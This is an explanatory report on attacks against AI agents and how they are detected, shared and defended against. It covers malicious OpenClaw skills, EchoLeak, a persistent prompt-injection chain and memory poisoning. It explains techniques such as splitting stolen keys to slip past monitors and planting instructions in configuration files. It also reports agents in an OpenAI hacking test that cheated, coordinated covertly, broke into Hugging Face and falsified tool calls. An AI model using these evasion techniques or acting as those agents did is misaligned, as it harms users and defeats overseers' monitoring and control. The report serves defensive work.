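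OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer and can read files and run commands. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code, and many get them from a public registry called ClawHub. Trellix's *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a campaign known as ClawHavoc, in which criminals uploaded more than 350 malicious skills. They gave some of them names very similar to that of ClawHub's official command-line tool. They also used networks of bots to inflate the download counts until the skills appeared among the top rated, rather than waiting to build up trust.

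A typical skill contained instructions for the agent to tell its user, falsely, that it couldn't continue without a program called AuthTool. Windows users who agreed downloaded a password-protected archive, which network scanners couldn't open. Mac users pasted in a disguised command that installed NovaStealer, which takes passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and a file in which OpenClaw records its activity.

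The malware left ordinary traces, which Trellix published: hashes of the Mac and Windows versions, a folder where the Mac version stores files, and two server addresses. The addresses differ by one digit. Both may be correct, but the second could be a typo, so a company should confirm it before blocking it.

Researchers also uploaded a skill to ClawHub to demonstrate the danger, and it recorded more than 4,000 downloads. Those downloads don't belong in any count of criminal infections. They may not represent 4,000 people either, because anyone can easily inflate the registry's figures, as criminals have done with bots.

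### Why advisory counts don't measure safety

A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw in a product, usually with the version that fixes it. In June 2026 OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, surveyed 53 projects for building or running agents, 28 of them coding agents. Help Net Security lists the five with the most advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
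| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

n8n isn't necessarily the least safe of the five, because a popular project attracts more researchers and a careful developer may publish flaws that another would fix quietly. For example, after the March attack, LiteLLM hired outside auditors and began paying researchers for reports of flaws, then announced several fixes together. Its advisory count rose because people were looking harder, and users who installed the fixes were safer than before.

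The flaws also differ greatly in importance. One of the flaws that LiteLLM announced was critical but affected only installations with an optional login feature switched on. Trellix reports that an audit of OpenClaw found 512 flaws, eight of them critical. Some of the worst products may have no advisories at all. The publisher of postmark-mcp, for example, had no reason to warn anyone about the line of code they had added.

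For a company choosing an agent, it is more useful to know how serious the flaws were, whether they affect its own set-up and how quickly the developer fixed them.

### What would have stopped these attacks?

According to FutureSearch, 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements that allowed one of the malicious versions in March. Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package they use. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe in March because its builders had fixed the versions it contained, but that did not protect it in October, when the attackers replaced the image itself.

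Choosing a version by its tag doesn't always protect users. TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so users who had chosen an older version received the malware anyway. Choosing the version by its hash would have protected them. Staying on one of the fifteen clean releases would also have protected postmark-mcp users, but sticking to one version wouldn't have helped people who installed an OpenClaw skill that was malicious from the start.

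PyPI recommends setting installation tools to ignore very new packages, for example those less than three days old. This waiting period would have prevented both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious packages were on PyPI for only 2 hours 32 minutes in March and 1 hour 44 minutes in October. It would also have prevented TeamPCP's attack on the telephone package telnyx, which came three days after the first LiteLLM attack and lasted 3 hours 42 minutes. With postmark-mcp, waiting would have helped only if someone had noticed the extra line in time.

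Waiting to install a new version works partly because other people install it right away. FutureSearch found the March malware when the new version crashed a machine that had installed it. If everyone had waited, that crash wouldn't have happened, and researchers who scan new packages would have had to find the malware on PyPI, where developers create 700 to 800 new projects every day.

Waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users update, and it plans to give some fixes to customers privately first. PyPI's answer is to let urgent security updates skip the waiting period, as some update tools already do.

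A digital signature shows which person or release system produced a file and that nobody has changed it since. FutureSearch claims that Trusted Publishers, PyPI's scheme of short-lived tokens tied to a project's release process, would have prevented the March attack. That seems right, because the attackers bypassed that process with a stolen long-lived token. In October they took control of the process itself, so the malicious release carried valid signatures.

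Users could still have caught it by checking where the code came from. The container image's build records listed the false "Berri-AI" repository, so a program that accepted only builds from "BerriAI" would have rejected the image. Checking the source would not have helped with postmark-mcp, because its own publisher added the malicious line.

**Restricted credentials.** A security scanner doesn't need permission to publish software. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate environment without the PyPI token, the attackers could not have stolen the token that way. LiteLLM is now separating its tests, scans and publishing for this reason. In October, one of the stolen tokens belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, who could switch off the protections on its code.

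Users can limit the damage in the same way. If a developer loads an unfamiliar model on a machine with no passwords and no internet access, a reverse shell in the model can't steal passwords or connect to the attacker. The owners of the accounts agent could let an email add-on send messages but not open supplier files, although the add-on would still have access to every message it sent.

**Inventories.** An inventory is a list of the packages, models, datasets and add-ons that a system uses, with their versions and sources. A company can use it to check quickly whether an attack affects its system, though it doesn't stop the attack. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the one that Python programs use to reach Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM was able to tell its users that its code had never used the Mistral package.

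The list has to include components that come with other components. The copy of LiteLLM that crashed FutureSearch's machine came with an add-on, so a list of only what the engineers had chosen to install would not have included it.

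## How do security teams tell that an agent has been hijacked?

A fraudster who hijacks the accounts agent with a hidden instruction never has to log in. The agent sends the fraudster's email from its usual server, with its own credentials and a tool the company approved, so each entry in the logs can look like ordinary work. By contrast, a thief who steals the password to the agent's mailbox has to log in from somewhere, and the company may notice an unfamiliar computer.

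*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls a hijacked agent a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that has legitimate authority and misuses it when prompted by someone with less authority. An analyst has to compare what the agent did with what its user asked for, then look for text that explains the difference.

### What the company has to record

Suppose the accounts agent has paid $40,000 into an account that the supplier doesn't recognise. To find out why, an analyst needs six kinds of record:

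- the source of everything the agent read, such as an email's sender or a page's address, with the text as the model received it
- every tool call with its arguments, the details the agent filled in, such as the amount and the account number
- every note the agent saved to its memory, and what it had just read
- every change to the agent's configuration, meaning its standing instructions, add-ons and permissions
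- every approval, with what the person saw before giving it
- every outgoing connection

The tool-call log might show that the agent took the account number from its memory, and the memory log might show that it saved the number on Monday. The record of sources might then link the number to an invoice containing white text. Without that last record, the company would know that the agent had paid the wrong account, but not whether the cause was fraud, an outdated file or a mistake by the model.

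MITRE (2026) examined four attacks on OpenClaw, two of which an analyst could easily miss. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet and could give the agents orders through the chat window. In a log, those orders would look like the owner's requests unless the log also recorded where each connection came from. In the other, one click on a malicious link let an attacker switch off the setting that makes OpenClaw ask for confirmation. Approvals would then stop appearing in the log while the actions continued.

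### Leaks that appear only in network records

In June 2025, Aim Security described EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that seem to be addressed to a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, even if the employee never opened it. The instructions make Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sends those details out when it tries to load the image.

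The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would forward requests to them. A network log would therefore have shown a connection to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

Lan and colleagues measured how often a hijacked agent's reply shows no sign of a leak. They gave an agent based on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B a secret key and asked it to summarise web pages with planted instructions. In 423 of 480 runs, the agent contacted the attacker's server. In 95% of those runs, its reply to the user looked harmless, so an analyst who read only the replies would have missed about 400 leaks.

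In half of the runs, the instructions told the agent to split the key into four pieces and send each separately. This worked less reliably. The agent contacted the server in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% of the others. But the first request contained recognisable secret data in only 26% of the runs, compared with 97%. A monitor that checks requests one at a time could easily miss the pieces, so it should also compare requests from the same session. (The paper's figure for the first three requests combined is lower than its figure for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition.)

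The experiment favoured the attacker because the key was in plain view and the model followed almost any instruction, so the attack's success rate is weak evidence about current agents. Lan and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of zero because the agent never contacted the attacker's server after reading 120 harmless pages, but those pages gave it no reason to. Security teams don't know in advance which servers belong to attackers, and an agent that browses the web contacts unfamiliar servers all day.

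Further tests covered several defences, with 30 runs for each. A warning in the system prompt reduced leaks from 100% to 67% of runs, and labelling the web text as untrusted made no difference. A list of permitted domains blocked every leak, although the agent still tried to leak data each time. This is good evidence for putting limits outside the model. However, the test used an obviously external domain, and the EchoLeak attack got round such a list by using a domain the company trusted.

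Another filter looked for words such as "password" in outgoing addresses, and a third looked for random-looking strings. No leaks got past them either, but the agent also attempted far fewer, at rates of 23% and 0%. The filters inspect requests only after the model has written them, so they probably didn't cause the drop, and something else in those tests may have differed.

### How a web page took lasting control of OpenClaw

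The most detailed of MITRE's four cases is a demonstration, with no real victim, by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single request to summarise a web page gave the researchers control of the agent in all its later conversations.

The table lists the steps of the attack in order. The techniques come from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and the traces are what an analyst could expect each step to leave.

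| What happens | Technique | Trace | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw fetches the page, which contains planted instructions | Indirect prompt injection | The page's address and text | Filter incoming text |
| It downloads a script and runs it | AI agent tool invocation | The command, a new process and a connection | Restrict tools when the agent has read untrusted text |
| The script adds instructions to one of OpenClaw's settings files | Modify AI agent configuration | A change to the file that the user didn't make | Require the user's approval for changes |
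| Each new conversation begins with those instructions | AI agent context poisoning | The added text in saved system prompts | Protect stored context and separate the agent's components |
| OpenClaw visits the attacker's server for new tasks | Command and control through an AI agent | Repeated requests to one address | Permit only listed domains |
| It sends the attacker the user's stored keys | Exfiltration through an agent's tools | A read of the key file, then an outgoing connection | Require a person's approval |

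The page succeeded partly because it imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate the model's reasoning from other text. The model then processed the attacker's text as if it were its own completed reasoning. An analyst could search incoming pages for these markers, which are unlikely to appear on ordinary websites.

Once the script had finished, no malicious program had to keep running. The attacker's instructions were a few lines of plain English in a file that OpenClaw is supposed to read. By default, OpenClaw carries out the tasks in that file every 30 minutes, which would produce 48 requests a day to the attacker's server. Security teams already look for such regular contact when they hunt malware. But the researchers also showed they could make the agent check for tasks whenever its user greeted it. The requests would then come at irregular times, while the user was working and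 the network was busy.

Restarting the agent or blocking the original page wouldn't end the attack. The company would have to restore the file, replace every key the agent could read, and look for other ways the attacker had kept access. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a separate demonstration in which an injection connected OpenClaw to a chat account the attacker controlled and used scheduled tasks to reinforce its changes to another of the agent's files. An analyst who restored that file but missed the scheduled tasks might find the attacker's instructions in it again the next day.

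An attacker may not need the user to ask for a summary either. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes taking over an OpenClaw agent by emailing it, without the user doing anything. The accounts agent also opens its mail without a user's involvement.

According to its document, MITRE was still investigating mitigations for changes to an agent's configuration, so the approval step in the table is a suggestion from McCauley and colleagues. PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's entry on command and control lists no mitigations. A list of permitted domains would have blocked this server, though perhaps not one behind a trusted address.

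OpenClaw's developers have changed some of what the researchers criticised. In February, the agent ran commands outside a sandbox unless the user turned one on. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* now lists a sandbox as the default, and describes wrapping outside text in random labels that an attacker can't easily imitate. But the labels protect only the text they enclose, and Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* reports that some content, such as a shared location, reached the model without them. A check for unauthorised changes to the configuration is still only a recommendation.

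OpenClaw also doesn't treat a prompt injection as a reportable flaw unless it breaks through a technical barrier. When Terra Security reported a way to plant instructions in the agent's workspace files, the developers declined to accept it as a reportable flaw. This policy is a defensible way to limit reports about a weakness that every language model shares. But a company that relies on numbered flaws for its threat intelligence will find EchoLeak and miss the HiddenLayer attack, because PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* doesn't link that attack to any numbered flaw.

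### Memory that doesn't record its sources

MITRE found that OpenClaw stored everything in its memory the same way, whether it came from the user, a web page or an add-on. It didn't assign levels of trust to the entries, and they never expired. The agent could therefore act on an old entry from a stranger as readily as on a recent instruction from its user.

If the accounts agent worked like this, its memory might contain "Harris Ltd bills quarterly", which a clerk typed, next to "Harris Ltd has changed banks", which came from an invoice. Both are short, plausible sentences, so a filter would be unlikely to flag the second. McCauley and colleagues showed that such a change can last by planting a harmless note that made OpenClaw write in capital letters in every later conversation.

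A company can make an agent's memory much easier to investigate by storing the source, date and task with each note. If the company later discovers that an invoice was malicious, it can delete everything the agent saved after reading it. These details have to carry over when the agent rewrites its notes. Otherwise, a summary that combines a clerk's note with a fraudster's would look like the agent's own work.

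MITRE rated memory poisoning as "demonstrated", meaning researchers had shown it could work, rather than "realized", its term for techniques used in real attacks. The companies that hid requests in "Summarize with AI" buttons had tried it on real users, but they did so for advertising, and there was no proof that it worked.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Willison named the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". The accounts agent has all three, because it searches supplier files, reads invoices from strangers and sends email. A hidden instruction could make it email the files to a fraudster. Removing any one of the three would prevent that theft.

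In October 2025 Meta published a broader version, the Agents Rule of Two. It concerns agents that work without supervision, and allows them at most two of three properties in a session:

- processing untrustworthy input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world

The third property includes making payments, so the rule is more useful for the accounts agent, which could pay a fraudulent invoice without revealing any private data.

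The accounts agent also breaks Meta's rule. The company could comply by having a clerk approve each payment and email. It could also split the work between two models, so that one without any tools reads the invoice and fills in a form with the amount, date and account number, and the other sees only the form. The form would have no room for a hidden order to email the supplier files, but it could still contain a false account number, so the company would have to check the number against something other than the invoice.

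Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can be enough to do harm. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can change things is dangerous even without private data. For example, if the company took away the accounts agent's access to the supplier files, a fraudster could still make it send customers a false payment request from the company's address.

Memory creates another problem because the limit applies to each session separately. The agent might read invoices in the morning without being able to make payments, then make payments in the afternoon without reading any outside text. Both sessions would follow the rule, but a note saved in the morning could redirect a payment in the afternoon. The company would have to treat the note as untrusted input, which it can do only if the memory records where the note came from.

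The researchers also disagree about whether agents should ask for approval before they use a tool. McCauley and colleagues think they should. Lan and colleagues reply that this removes much of the benefit of automation, and that users often can't judge a request that an attacker has described as a routine connection test. Both points seem right. The accounts department could interrupt people far less often by requiring approval only when a payment goes to a new account number. It could also show the clerk which document the number came from.

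### Checking actions and tracking origins

A monitor can look for tool calls that don't follow from the user's request. In 2025 Kaijie Zhu and colleagues published MELON, which runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If an accounts agent tries to email the supplier list in both runs, the instruction probably came from a document it read and not from the clerk using it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, MELON reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to less than 1%.

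But an attacker can write an instruction that takes effect only when the real request is present. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested MELON against attacks designed to defeat it, and most of the attacks succeeded. The extra run also takes time and costs money. MELON's first result fairly measures how well it catches attackers who don't know about it, and that may still be most attackers.

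Tracking where data came from relies less on guessing what an attacker will write. Lan and colleagues propose borrowing taint tracking from software security, though they didn't build or test it. The system would label outside text as untrusted when it arrives, and anything the agent derives from that text would keep the label. If labelled data reached a sensitive place, such as the address of an outgoing email, the system would block the action or ask the user. This could catch a stolen key sent in four pieces, even if no single piece looks suspicious.

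Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested a related design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts details from documents. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against fixed rules. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

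That is a modest loss, but the guarantee depends on how good the rules are. Almost everything the accounts agent handles comes from outsiders, so a rule against using outside data would stop it from paying anyone. The company would need a rule for each field. For example, the amount could come from the invoice, but the account number would have to come from a supplier record that a clerk had confirmed.

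### Manipulated, or acting unprompted?

An agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. If a clerk tells the accounts agent to clear a backlog by Friday, it might bypass the approval step because that is the quickest way to finish. The tool calls could look the same as those of a hijacked agent, but there would be no fraudster to find, and blocking every suspicious sender would not prevent a repeat.

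In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though no outsider had planted instructions for them. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a program. Some tasks were impossible, and many agents given one looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through a server meant for installing software packages and used it as a message board.

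OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in using ordinary indicators. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI staff to files the agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

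One earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on duty traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. A scan probably looks less alarming when it comes from a test of hacking ability. The same problem would arise with any agent whose normal work resembles an attack.

These records show what the agents did, but determining whether they had been manipulated also required their instructions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the original instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. The transcripts show that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined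 in anyway, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they might not have regarded their work as cheating.

The board complicates this account because agents there received requests and assignments from other agents, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. Of the 533 agents already using the board before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. A message from another agent could work much like an indirect prompt injection, even though all the agents involved belonged to OpenAI.

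Some of the behaviour clearly began without such messages. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, before the first board existed, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to reach the internet through the package server because its task required files it couldn't open. Investigators could measure the messages' effect by rerunning an agent many times from the same point, with and without them. METR couldn't do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. The logs therefore show what the agents read, wrote and did, but not what each would have done without the messages.

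METR estimates that its transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and it found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use different records from the ones METR received. Either way, a company should record tool calls and connections on a system that the agent can't reach, and compare them with the agent's own transcript.

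METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and its researchers sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

OpenAI later tried its auto-review system on some records of the incident. The system uses a second model to check risky tool calls before they run, and OpenAI reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is encouraging because the check doesn't depend on finding an attacker's text, so it could catch both a hijacked agent and one that exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI calls the result preliminary, chose the records after the fact and gives no false-positive rate.

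After an action is flagged, the company still has to find its cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting round restrictions. The owners of the accounts agent couldn't tell from their logs whether training had reinforced its behaviour. If they found no planted text and the agent repeated the action in a clean test, they would have to restrict its permissions and take the evidence to the model's developer.

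## How are attacks recorded, shared and turned into defences?

If the owners of the accounts agent find a hidden payment instruction in an invoice, the same fraudster has probably targeted other companies too. To warn them, the owners need a name for the attack that others will recognise, somewhere to send the evidence, and enough detail for recipients to act on. Malware teams have had all of this for years. The names for attacks on AI are fairly well established, but the arrangements for sharing are patchy.

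### How MITRE ATLAS is built

ATLAS has four kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or taking data out. A technique is a method of achieving it. A case study describes each step of one attack and names the technique used. A mitigation is a defence against particular techniques. An analyst could record the hidden invoice as prompt injection, under the tactic Execution. If the agent then emailed the supplier files to the fraudster, she would add the technique Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) lists filters on the model and telemetry logging among the mitigations for prompt injection.

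ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The first covers how much access the attacker has to the model, from sending it queries to holding its weights. The second covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

The shared tactics let an analyst describe an attack as one sequence, from a stolen password to a poisoned model. But the links between the two catalogues are incomplete. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found explicit cross-references in ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 ATT&CK techniques it studied, and had to match the rest itself. Updates to one catalogue can also make it inconsistent with the other. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, while the ATLAS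 release of 27 May still had Defense Evasion.

ATLAS has grown quickly:

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The first two rows come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE's own data file, reproduced in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), lists the 101 techniques. Other articles give 170 for the same release because they include sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of a technique.

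### Maturity labels

Since September 2025, each technique in ATLAS has had a label for the strongest evidence behind it. MITRE defines three:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: testers have used it effectively on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The labels are useful to a company that can't prepare for 101 techniques at once. However, one real incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized", so the label covers both techniques that an attacker has used once and those that criminals use every day. A broad technique can also get the label because of one crude attack, even if its more dangerous forms exist only in laboratories. And criminals may already be using a technique labelled "demonstrated" without being detected.

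The case studies also mix real attacks with exercises. EC-Council notes that some are demonstrations by testers, such as the MITRE and Microsoft exercises with adversarial inputs, although CyberDefenders calls them real attacks on real systems. One real attack targeted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

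ATLAS entries often start with a security company. Zenity, which sells protection for agents, says it contributed a case study of SesameOp, malware that received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API. That case led to a new technique, AI Service API. SesameOp used an AI service to attack ordinary computers, so not every ATLAS case study is an attack on AI. Zenity also helped add AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an agent into clicking or copying something harmful. Its example, a purchasing agent that downloads a file from a supplier's page, is hypothetical.

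### Faster releases, and AI in ATT&CK

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced in May that ATLAS would move to monthly releases. It also described ATLAS's first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of a new threat, which appears to be MITRE's February investigation of OpenClaw. The monthly schedule is harder to confirm, because EC-Council's article of 19 August still gave the May figures for the catalogue's size. Either the article was out of date or the catalogue hadn't grown.

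ATT&CK has also started to cover AI. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces version 20, which adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. ATT&CK now links techniques to 182 named groups and 971 pieces of software, which helps analysts assess what a particular group is likely to do next. ATLAS is much less useful for this, partly because hidden text rarely identifies its author.

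The names for attacks are still changing. In September 2025 MITRE renamed a technique in its catalogue from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, so older reports use a name that is no longer listed. On 9 November NIST (2026) published a new draft of its classification of attacks, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which adds an index of attacks on agents. The draft refers to "SI" (super intelligence) systems, so anyone searching for "AI" could miss it. NIST is taking comments until 18 December. For now, a team should record an attack's technique number and the catalogue's release date along with its name.

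### Three other databases

The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms that involve AI, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Its entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition error that contributed to a wrongful arrest. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts weaknesses in models and datasets, including bias. One report describes a model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in India" differently when the country changed. MITRE runs CVE, a long-established list, with US government funding. The list gives a number to each publicly known flaw in a product, such as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

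| Database | What it accepts | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attacks, both real and demonstrated | 57 case studies (May 2026) | Contributors choose the cases |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm involving AI | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) | Most entries aren't attacks |
| AVID | Weaknesses in models and data | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports | Few contributors |
| CVE | Specific flaws in products | More than 300,000 records, mostly unrelated to AI | A model's general weaknesses fit badly |

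Krawczyk and colleagues, who supply the figures for the two AI databases, consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable sources. The Incident Database holds 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four each, so an analyst can often compare several accounts of one event. Its basic fields, such as the date and the organisation involved, are nearly always filled in, but the optional fields that would help a security team most, such as the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure, are often empty.

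Krawczyk and colleagues found ten reports on AVID's website: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025, so a security team couldn't rely on it for news of current attacks. They also describe AVID as covering only the development of AI systems, although the sample report they reproduce, on the biased film ratings, is labelled "Deployment".

A CVE record is usually more exact, because it names the product and the affected versions. But the product's maker often writes the record, and a record isn't evidence that anyone has used the flaw. The US government keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CVE works best when somebody can fix the flaw. EchoLeak qualified because Microsoft could close that particular route for getting data out of Copilot, but no version of the software fixes a language model's general tendency to follow planted text.

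### Why these counts don't show how common attacks are

An attack enters a public database only if the victim notices it, recognises that AI was involved, tells someone, and an editor or contributor writes it up. Suppose companies notice half of the attacks on their agents, recognise the AI's part in a fifth of those, and report a tenth of the remainder. A thousand attacks would then produce

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 records.

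If attacks fell to 750 the next year but companies reported twice the share, there would be 15 records. The database would show a 50% rise even though attacks fell by a quarter.

ATLAS gained 24 case studies between September 2025 and May 2026. Cunningham and Dotter credit one project, in which MITRE worked with 16 companies, with more than 20 new case studies. The project and the count don't cover exactly the same period, but the increase probably reflects how many people were writing entries at least as much as how many attacks took place.

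The largest attack count attributed to ATLAS, 500, is doubtful. Krawczyk and colleagues, citing a 2025 preprint by Olutimehin and colleagues, report that an analysis of the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset" recorded 500 attacks, of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployed systems. But ATLAS had only 33 case studies in September 2025, and MITRE's release notes count tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, with no dataset of that name. The percentages convert to exactly 268, 176 and 56 attacks, so the preprint may well have used a real table with 500 rows. The figures are not reliable evidence about attacks until somebody establishes who compiled that table and from what.

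Krawczyk and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Tidjon and Khomh, which found that convolutional neural networks, a kind of model used mainly for images, were among the most frequent targets in 89 attack scenarios. Researchers in those years mostly attacked image models, so a collection that includes their demonstrations would show this pattern regardless of which models criminals attacked.

Malware analysts have a better basis for counting. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that Picus Labs examined more than 1.1 million malicious files and matched about 15.5 million actions to ATT&CK. Picus found that use of the technique by which ransomware locks victims' data had declined by 38%. The files aren't a random sample of attacks either, but there are enough of them to at least show whether one technique is rising or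 falling relative to another. The closest equivalents for AI are the searches of Common Crawl and GitHub, which count planted text but don't show who read it.

### Who shares what

MITRE has run AI Incident Sharing since October 2024, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense presents it alongside ATLAS. Any organisation can submit an incident, and organisations that MITRE accepts as members receive anonymised accounts of others' incidents. Anonymity makes companies more willing to report, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much information the service holds or how good that information is.

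The US government has relied mainly on voluntary sharing. In January 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, with checklists of what companies should report about an attack or a weakness. The 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share such information lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November for a limited time. After that six-week gap, company lawyers may reasonably hesitate to rely on the law. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, but set no opening date.

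Industry groups have a longer record of sharing. Banks exchange warnings through FS-ISAC, whose AI working group published its common list of attacks in 2024 to give members a shared vocabulary. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The company that runs the accounts agent isn't a large developer, so it would see only what those members choose to pass on.

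The developers also publish threat reports, though these mostly concern criminals who use AI as a weapon. Guru and colleagues released some of their findings through Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which many security teams already read. Selection affects their figures too, because the 832 banned accounts included only those Anthropic knew enough about to assess thoroughly, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026).

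Notices of individual incidents are scattered across different publishers. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites a numbered notice from the UK AI Security Institute, several posts by Anthropic, a Meta blog post, and an OpenAI page with notices on three incidents and nine reports of misbehaving models. It cites NBC News for an incident at Google. Most of these documents concern what models did during security tests, without an outside attacker. An analyst who wanted to compare them would have to find each one and check whether the organisations used the same words for the same things.

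### What companies have to report by law

Legal duties to report incidents depend mostly on the harm done, and few attacks on AI must be reported regardless of harm. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights if it results in death or injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

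Neither law would require a company to report that its accounts agent had paid $40,000 to a fraudster. If the agent had also emailed out personal data, European privacy law would normally give the company 72 hours to tell a regulator. But the regulator would mainly be concerned with the people whose data had leaked, and the company could meet its duty without any other accounts department learning about the white text.

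### What gets in the way

Removing private data from a report of a prompt injection can prevent the recipient from reproducing the attack, because it may work only with the original supplier names, earlier messages and system prompt. An analyst can sometimes replace these with invented equivalents, provided she checks that the attack still works before sending the report.

A working attack is also useful to criminals, and once published it may keep working against thousands of agents whose owners have no update to install. A sensible compromise is to give the attack's full text to the model's developer and a small trusted group, and to publish only how the text was hidden and the action it was meant to trigger. Outsiders then have to trust that the attack works, because they can't test it.

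Developers sometimes change a model or its filters without changing the product's name. A recipient who tries a reported attack and sees it fail can't tell whether the developer has fixed the problem, the application is different, or the attack failed by chance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* argues that defenders can offer only statistical assurances about such systems.

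The largest gap in the records may be attacks that nobody recognises. If an attack causes an accounts department to pay the wrong account, the department will often record it as ordinary invoice fraud or a model error, especially if it kept no copy of the text the model received. Even a company that understands what happened has little reason to disclose the attack, because customers will assume that a competitor that has disclosed nothing is safer.

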